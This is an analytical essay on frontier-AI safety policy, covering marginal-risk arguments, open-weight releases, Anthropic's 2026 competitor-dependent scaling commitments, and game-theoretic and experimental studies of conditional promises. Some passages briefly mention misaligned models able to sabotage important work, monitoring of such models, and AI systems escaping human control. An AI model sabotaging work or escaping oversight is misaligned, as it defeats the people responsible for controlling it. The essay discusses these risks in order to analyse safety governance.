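*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, uses a similar case to attack the whole idea of marginal risk. A virus laboratory with bad security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. The post rightly concludes that this doesn't excuse the first laboratory. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would lead to the same conclusion, because the two could leak independently and the first still adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk. The example is a good objection to excusing oneself by pointing at others, but the perfect substitutes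 are a harder case, because the calculation is correct there and still misses the harm.

If developer B's model is more capable, developer A can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, while B's adds one point. B could make that increase less noticeable by releasing two upgrades that add half a point each. The LessWrong post also makes this criticism, and suggests that limiting how fast risk rises would make more sense than limiting each step.

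### Models that nobody can withdraw

So far both labs have been able to withdraw their models, but B will lose that ability if it publishes its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional.

Once B's weights are public, A's calculation is much more convincing. The 2% will remain whatever A does, and the two labs can no longer remove it by withdrawing together. Parfit's point still applies to B's original decision, but A now has little to gain from restraint.

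Before B publishes, however, B's marginal risk is larger than it looks. Suppose there is an even chance that A will add safeguards next year that reduce the risk from its model to zero. If B doesn't release, the expected risk next year is 1%. If B does, it is 2%, because attackers will still have B's model even if A fixes its own. B's release adds no risk this year but adds one percentage point next year, which a lab will miss if it compares an open release only with what is available on the day.

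Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could do with it after retraining, since outsiders can remove its safeguards. They also want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. If people discover only after release that an open model is unacceptably dangerous, its developer can't recall it and must rely on defenses elsewhere.

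### The case for marginal analysis

Marginal analysis is useful because it shows what a decision would change. Suppose lab A can afford either strong safeguards for its model or a program that helps hospitals and power companies fix their software. The safeguards would not reduce the risk while lab B's unguarded model is available. If the program would reduce the risk from 2% to 1.5%, A should pay for the program. A lab that looked only at absolute risk would choose the safeguards.

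Added risk is also often easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence about how likely a given model is to cause one, but testers can find out whether the model helps people more than the tools they already have. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats added risk as one of the features that make a danger suitable for a safety framework.

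Tse and colleagues use the same idea to decide how much scrutiny an open model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets simplified checks. That seems a sensible way to use scarce testers, but Z.ai, one of the organizations behind the proposal, publishes open models and would benefit from the lighter checks whenever its models were well behind. They also note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so labs will often lack the evidence to claim low marginal risk.

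### A baseline that keeps rising

The strongest objection is that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Suppose regulators allow any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the existing yearly risk, and five labs in turn release models that each add 0.4. Every release passes, but together they add 2 points. If regulators had measured risk against the world before AI, the second release would have failed because it would have brought the total to 0.8 points.

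A pre-AI baseline for judging a model's risk excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use, and warns that with post-AI baselines each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. This would happen if each release added a fixed percentage of the current total. At 5% each, 20 releases would multiply the risk by about 2.7.

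A rising baseline also affects who gets the blame. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whichever AI comes first has a 10% chance of being safe enough to prevent disaster. The risk of extinction is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and about 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. But the three are identical, so each can call itself the third and accept responsibility for only 2.9 points. Those shares add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

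A fixed baseline avoids this problem but brings back the waste, because a late and mediocre model that adds nothing to what attackers already have looks as dangerous as the first of its kind when measured against 2021. Developers would do better to report both the marginal risk, which shows what their own decision changes, and the total risk compared with a world without AI, which shows when the combined danger has become too great. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's 2026 policy has disclosure and approval rules for arguments based on marginal risk, but a company can accurately disclose its own share of the risk and still have no plan for the total.

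## Anthropic's 2026 commitments tied to competitors

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this policy with one under which its duty to delay a model depends on its competitors.

### The promise to pause

Under the old policy, a model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability needed a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, was mainly intended to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

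thezvi quotes the key passage on what would happen if Anthropic fell short. The company committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. From October 2024 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a threshold first, but the default was still to wait.

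GovAI points out that the 2026 rewrite reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. In that case, the old policy kept the strong protections in place, while the new one doesn't require them. The rewrite didn't remove any protections Anthropic already had, only changed the rules for future ones.

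### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on many developers, so no single company can keep it low, and a company that paused alone would fall behind and leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that, with AI advancing so fast, the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

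This is a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a weaker reason to drop the promise altogether. Anthropic could have kept a duty to delay for a fixed period, such as three months, and then reconsidered. A delay that short would probably not make Anthropic fall behind the leading labs.

The rewrite also had causes largely unrelated to rivals. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their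 attention to competitiveness and growth.

The higher safety levels also looked too hard for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined these levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

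Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring a threshold crossed might therefore have meant stopping the company. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

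Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is persuasive, but it applies to any strict promise, even one made by a company with no competitors. Making the promise conditional doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic still decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold at which its new duties begin.

Karnofsky also disagrees with the policy's description of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, one that the labs could solve if each could rely on the others to slow down. If he is right, some rivals would keep going regardless of what Anthropic promised, and a commitment to be careful when everyone else is careful would rarely apply.

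### What Anthropic will do alone

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarizes both.

| Capability | Anthropic's plan, whatever others do | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
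| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | Show the same for well-resourced teams |
| Being able to sabotage important work if misaligned | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Show that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
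| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | Show that neither governments, employees nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own plan is widest for automated AI research, where a developer following the recommendations would need to protect its model from theft by governments and from misuse by its own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic's plan consists mostly of projects that would help it reach that level of protection.

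Many of those projects come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly, but the goals are not hard commitments. By April 2026, it had met one goal by launching its planned security research projects, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. GovAI notes that even for Anthropic's unconditional plans, it is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't carry them out.

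### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic is bound to go beyond these plans only in the situations listed in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
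| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

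When Anthropic has a significant lead, it promises to delay a model to work on safety, but not to wait until the model is safe. Suppose its nearest rival is ten months behind. If the necessary protections take six months, Anthropic finishes them before releasing the model. If they take eighteen, Anthropic loses its lead first, and the duty to delay ends with the protections unfinished. Anthropic doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. The duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its rivals, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, so a rumor about a competitor's unreleased model might be enough to end it.

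The commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, because both apply when rivals are safe enough to be trusted with the lead. Anthropic then can't argue that delaying would let a reckless developer get ahead. OpenAI promises to stop competing and assist the rival, while Anthropic promises only to catch up on safety before continuing.

The upleveling commitment is the easiest to trigger, because one competitor with one better protection is enough. It also covers protections that take a lot of resources, because the test is whether Anthropic could adopt the measure with about the same resources as the competitor. If a rival uses a fifth of its computing power for monitoring and Anthropic could do the same with a similar share, Anthropic can't refuse because of the computing power required.

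Both commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models, so they don't cover most of the dangers Anthropic lists. A model might be able to replace the world's few experts on new biological weapons without being able to automate AI research. Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay such a model, even if the company had a long lead or every rival had better safeguards.

### When a model is highly capable

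A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a single year would have to deliver roughly that much. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. In July 2026, Anthropic also ruled out cases where AI tools merely keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. A lab could therefore rely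 heavily on AI to do its research and still not reach the threshold.

Anthropic may nonetheless have reached the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling.

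It is not clear what this means for Appendix A, because its commitments concern highly capable models, while a doubled rate of progress describes the whole company. The most natural reading is that Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model soon. The commitment for when it is in the lead covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the part of that test about its own capabilities may already be satisfied. Its obligations would then depend on its competitors. Clear evidence that nobody else is close would be hard to find, given how quickly OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April. Without it, only the commitment to match careful competitors could require a delay. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

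### One careful competitor and one careless one

Appendix A has no scenario for a mixed field. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with unfinished protections, and two competitors, B and C, might be close behind. The table shows when Anthropic would have to delay.

| B | C | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Far behind | Yes, while its lead lasts |
| Close and careful | Far behind | Yes, until it matches B |
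| Close and careful | Close and careful | Yes, until it matches both |
| Close and careful | Close and careless | No |
| Close and careful | Close, but its safety work is secret | No |

The duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* close competitor can make a good case for safety, so C's carelessness alone removes it. Anthropic then no longer has to match B, even though B's good behavior hasn't changed. Only the upleveling commitment still applies to B's protections, and it doesn't necessarily require a delay. The duty also doesn't apply if C is careful but publishes little, because Anthropic won't have strong evidence. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless or secretive.

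OpenAI's clause on lower safeguards requires it to keep its safeguards above a careless rival's. Appendix A sets no such floor for Anthropic, but Anthropic's unconditional plans, including the ASL-3 protections, don't weaken when a rival's safeguards do. OpenAI's promise would therefore be stronger than Anthropic's if the careless rival had fairly good safeguards, but weaker if the rival had none.

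The exemption is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control, because a model that escapes human control adds to the danger from C's model instead of replacing it. Suppose the chance of a loss-of-control disaster is 0.5% for B's model and 4% for C's, while for Anthropic's it is 2% if the model is released now and 0.5% after a delay. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6.4% without the delay and 5% with it. Delaying would remove more than a fifth of the total risk, even though C is still careless.

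Anthropic would reply that its delay could make C more dangerous by giving C the lead and the customers whose payments fund its next model. In this example, the delay would do more harm than good if it raised C's risk from 4% to more than about 5.4%. A long pause could do that, but a pause of a few weeks is much less likely to. Anthropic could have committed to delaying for a limited time in a mixed field, at least for dangers that come from the model itself.

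The exemption can also continue after its original cause is gone. If B had adopted the same commitment, B would also be exempt because of C. Once Anthropic and B had both gone ahead with weak protections, each would give the other a reason not to delay, even if C then left the market.

### The freedom to pause

Anthropic can still pause when Appendix A doesn't require it to. Anthropic says this was already true under version 3.0, and that it clarified the wording in version 3.1 because readers had found it confusing. Its promise to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover would apply to B and C.

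A promise to consider something is much weaker than a promise to do it, but the wording matters because without it, an executive who wanted to continue could have argued that Appendix A listed the only situations in which Anthropic would stop. Karnofsky, too, thinks that pausing alone to raise the alarm could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time. But he objects to committing to it in advance, since a pause without convincing evidence of danger might look like crying wolf.

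In a second post on the policy, thezvi worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to stop if nothing requires it to keep that ability. He also promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself. Anthropic has since used its freedom to pause model releases at least once, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

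### Going ahead because others already pose the risk

Anthropic also has rules for the opposite decision, in which it goes ahead with a model partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. They apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry. Anthropic must then explain in its usual Risk Report how its models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, and how this affected its assessment. It must also explain any benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, such as for safety research, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

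Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the two executives who normally do.

Anthropic's disclosure rules are better than OpenAI's in one important respect. They cover any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, if Anthropic has judged the industry's absolute risk to be high. OpenAI can take rivals' models into account without announcing it, unless it formally lowers its requirements.

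But the rules don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add. thezvi objects that, in contrast to the old footnote, Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first even if the added risk is not small. This is true when Anthropic's lead is narrow, but Appendix A still requires Anthropic to delay if it clearly has a long lead and the model is highly capable.

The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The main dispute is often whether those risks are unavoidable. In the earlier example of two labs with identical dangerous models, each lab could call the other's model unavoidable, even though together they could remove the whole danger.

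The timing of approval is another weakness, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rule on approval by the board and the Trust refers only to Risk Reports. The sensible reading is that the board and the Trust should approve a decision based on marginal risk before Anthropic acts on it, and the company could easily make that explicit. thezvi considers it the policy's most important omission that no check is required before release.

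GovAI doubts that disclosure can replace a pause as a warning. A company that stops work on a valuable product gives a credible signal that it believes the danger is real. If a company instead publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway, the public and governments are less likely to react.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics on LessWrong had read the old policy as a firm promise to pause, and some Anthropic employees had encouraged that reading. thezvi quotes one critic, Oliver Habryka, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When someone complained in an earlier online exchange that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the person seemed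 not to have read the policy.

After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had only been saying where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is consistent with what he said, but it would not have reassured the person he was answering, because someone who asks when a company will stop also wants to know whether it can change its answer when it reaches that point.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He argues that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also points to METR's 2023 proposal for such policies, which suggested an escape clause. The clause would let a developer continue after exhausting other ways of stopping reckless rivals, but require it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities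 that its work was no longer safe.

The history partly supports both sides. From October 2024, Anthropic had a broad exception that applied when rivals were careless. The earlier exception was narrow, so readers in the first year had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise.

Several of the critics still think Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy. Habryka calls the policy unworkable and says pausing because of it would have been a mistake, but he wants the company held accountable for making a promise it couldn't keep. thezvi takes a similar view and thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of waiting until the promise became inconvenient, but he thinks breaking it has made future cooperation between labs and governments harder. He also sees a pattern, because people had earlier come to believe that Anthropic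 would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, concedes that the company misjudged how favorable the political environment would be. He defends the new commitments as an attempt to find promises that still have some influence, and points to the greater role of outside reviewers. Anthropic must now obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. This is a real gain in openness, but reviewers can only publish their criticisms, not stop the company as the old promise was supposed to.

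The two GovAI researchers at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks once it had dropped its promise to pause. They became more positive as they studied the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that it admit openly that competition constrained it, since they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

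They still think Anthropic should do more. If the problem is one of collective action, then by its own reasoning the company should push harder for regulation than it has. They also suggest unconditional promises that would cost little, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. And they worry that the 11 companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, many modeled on Anthropic's, could cite the rewrite as a reason to weaken their own promises without taking on the new reporting that came with it.

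## Whether a conditional promise changes what rivals do

The replacement argument assumes that rivals' behavior is fixed, so a clause that depends on what rivals do can counter it only if the clause changes what they do. If rivals would act the same way without the clause, it only helps the developer adjust to them.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs, A and B, each choose between restraint, which means holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, and racing. The table shows how much each lab values each outcome, with A's score first.

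| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A scores one point more by racing, whatever developer B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An unconditional promise doesn't help A here. If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back, so B races and A gets nothing. Now suppose A promises to hold back only if B does, and sees B's choice before making its own. B can no longer race alone. It gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it holds back.

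The conditional promise also leaves A no worse off if B races anyway, because A then races too and gets 1, the same as without a promise. But the promise will change B's choice only if B believes that A will keep it. Once B has held back, A could get 4 by racing, and if B expects that, it will race from the start.

### When a lab can't see clearly

A will sometimes misjudge what B is doing. Let *d* be the chance that A detects racing when B races, and *f* the chance that A mistakes restraint for racing. B's average scores are then:

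if B restrains: 3(1 − *f*) + 0 × *f* = 3 − 3*f*
if B races: 4(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

B does better by restraining when 3 − 3*f* is greater than 4 − 3*d*, that is, when *d* − *f* is greater than 1/3.

| *d* | *f* | B's score if it restrains | B's score if it races | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Restrain |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | Restrain |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Race |
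| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | Race |

In the last row, A catches every case of racing, but only because it suspects B nearly all the time. B then has little reason to hold back, since A will probably race anyway. A lab therefore can't make up for poor evidence by assuming the worst about its rivals.

The threshold of 1/3 depends on the scores. If racing alone were worth 7 instead of 4, as it might be when the prize is AGI, B would get 7 − 6*d* by racing. With *f* at 0.1, A would have to catch racing about 72% of the time to deter B, compared with 43% when racing alone is worth 4.

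Even if a developer can reliably detect what a rival does, its promise won't influence the rival unless the rival knows about it, believes it and cares how the developer responds. Publishing a clause doesn't tell rivals much if they can't work out what they would have to do to meet its condition. OpenAI has never defined the "safety-conscious" project that it would stop competing with, so a rival can't set out to become one. Getting rivals to believe a promise is also hard, because companies can rewrite their own policies.

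Whether A's promise matters to B depends on who else is in the race. Suppose a third lab, C, will race whatever happens, and its racing hurts B as much as A's would. B then gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, no matter what A does, so A's promise has no effect on B's choice. B might also develop open-weight models for different customers and have little interest in how A protects its models.

### When each lab would rather hold back

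In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab's favorite outcome is to race alone. But a lab's leaders might worry that a rushed model would cause a disaster that hurts them too. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, and the other scores stay the same. B now prefers to restrain if A restrains (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if A races (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Whether both labs are restraining or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone.

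B's choice depends on how much it trusts A. If B thinks A will restrain with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it restrains when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races however much it trusts A, because racing always scores one point more than restraint.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this kind of comparison to identify what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain a lot from shared restraint, and lose a lot if everyone races. It also helps if a company loses little by holding back alone and gains little by racing alone. Any change in trust or payoffs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse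 isn't true.

If the labs are in an assurance game, a unilateral commitment can also work. When A promises to restrain itself whatever B does, B gets 3 by joining it and 2 by racing. Under a conditional promise, missed detections matter much less in this game than false alarms. B restrains itself as long as *f* is below (1 + *d*)/3, so even if A never notices racing, B will hold back if A wrongly suspects it less than a third of the time. A may still have reason to attach a condition, because it may not know which game it is in, and the condition protects it if B turns out to prefer racing alone.

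Repeated interaction can give labs a reason to cooperate, because a lab that races today may face retaliation later. Askell and colleagues expect a real race to involve many such interactions, but they caution that very rapid progress would make it more like a single round. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies only when a rival is close to AGI, and by then there may be few rounds left to punish a broken promise.

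Repeated interaction also creates more chances for a harmful mistake. If two labs each promise restraint only while the other shows it, they might review each other's conduct every few months. If each lab has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each review and never resumes restraint after one, the chance that both are still showing restraint after five reviews is about 35%. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can stop an error from starting a cycle of distrust. OpenAI's clause on lower safeguards doesn't provide for this, since it has no rule for restoring them when a rival withdraws its model.

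### A race in which nobody makes promises

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

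A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and teams gain less by cutting corners.

The paper calculates how much safety each team would choose if every team did what was best for itself, given three different levels of information about capability. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of a disaster in four cases.

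| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make these races more dangerous, and less enmity makes them safer. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. When everyone knows, the leader can see how close the second team is and lowers its safety to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. But more openness can also reduce the risk. In the last row, where enmity is lower, two teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

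In this model, information means knowledge of rivals' capabilities. The warning therefore applies to clauses that depend on how far ahead a developer is, since the developer needs that knowledge to follow them. It does not apply to letting rivals check each other's safeguards, because detecting restraint, as in the two-lab game, means observing safety.

The model also suggests that a leader's promise may not add much. A team with a large enough lead takes full precautions out of self-interest, even without a promise. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a significant lead therefore applies when the model predicts caution anyway, and ends when the race becomes close and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. The promise might still stop executives who misjudge the danger, but the model assumes that teams judge it correctly.

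Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would do much of both if OpenAI carried it out. But they model a race with a single finish line, in which only the winner's AI is dangerous. Their model therefore fits the last stage of a race to AGI much better than today's market, where several companies' AI systems can each do harm.

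### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Economists have used public goods games to test how people respond to each other's restraint. In these games, each player gains by keeping money, but the group gains if everyone contributes. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group earned 1.6 while the contributor lost 0.6. Students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. They played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

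Half the students gave more when others gave more, though most of them still gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four matched the others exactly. About 30% gave nothing, whatever the others did. According to the paper, contributions would keep falling in repeated play because some students give nothing and most of those who respond to others give less than they do.

The same bias could affect AI companies' promises to match a rival, though companies differ from students in a token experiment. If each lab does slightly less than it thinks the other is doing, both will end up doing very little. When OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must keep them above a careless rival's, and Anthropic promises to meet or exceed the risk reduction of careful rivals. On paper, these requirements rule out a bias toward doing less.

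Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested something closer to a clause that depends on what rivals do. He put 195 people in groups of five for 20 periods. Each person could keep 10 points or give them to a project that paid 6 points to every member. In some groups, people chose whether to give. In others, they could offer to give only if at least a certain number of others did, and a computer selected the largest set of givers that satisfied everyone's conditions.

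In the second half of the experiment, 93% of people contributed when they could make conditional offers, compared with 60% when they could not. In another version, each person had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew which of the others were in that position. Among those who could gain, 81% contributed with conditional offers and 53% without. The published study, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), also reports significantly higher contributions with conditional offers.

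This is the best evidence here that conditional promises can change behavior, but the result depended heavily on a computer that carried out every offer exactly, so nobody could break a promise or misread what another player had done. In the terms of the two-lab game, *d* was 1 and *f* was 0. Everyone in the group could also make conditional offers, whereas a lab usually writes its clause alone. Cooperation in the version with hidden differences fell sharply toward the end, partly because some people tried to free ride on a group that was already cooperating.

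The experiment also shows why the number of rivals in a condition matters. Suppose four people each offer to contribute if at least three others do, and the fifth refuses. The four contribute and get 24 points each, more than the 10 they would have kept. If each of the four instead requires all four others to contribute, the one refusal means that nobody does. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is like this second condition, because it requires strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. A condition that most of them be careful would still be met if one held out. That weaker condition makes sense only if the holdout doesn't make everyone else's care pointless. One careless developer might do so where the risk is misuse, but usually wouldn't where the risk is accidents.

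Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, studied a leader who makes a conditional promise to three followers. They found that the promise can help if it is credible and if keeping it makes a substantial difference to the followers. Both effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. A company at the front of a commercial race may look as though it would gain disproportionately, because its rivals' restraint would protect its position.

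### The European Union's offer

Outside the laboratory, the EU made a conditional promise on climate. In 2007 it agreed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered a 30% cut if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, according to their responsibilities and capabilities (statement recorded by the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, 2007). The 20% target became part of EU legislation agreed at the end of 2008 (EUbusiness).

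On December 7, 2009, the opening day of the Copenhagen climate conference, the EU withdrew its offer of a higher target because it considered other countries' offers inadequate, Chaffin and Harvey (2009) reported in the *Financial Times*. The EU wanted to push them into offering more. By the next month, a draft letter to the UN included the offer again, according to Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010).

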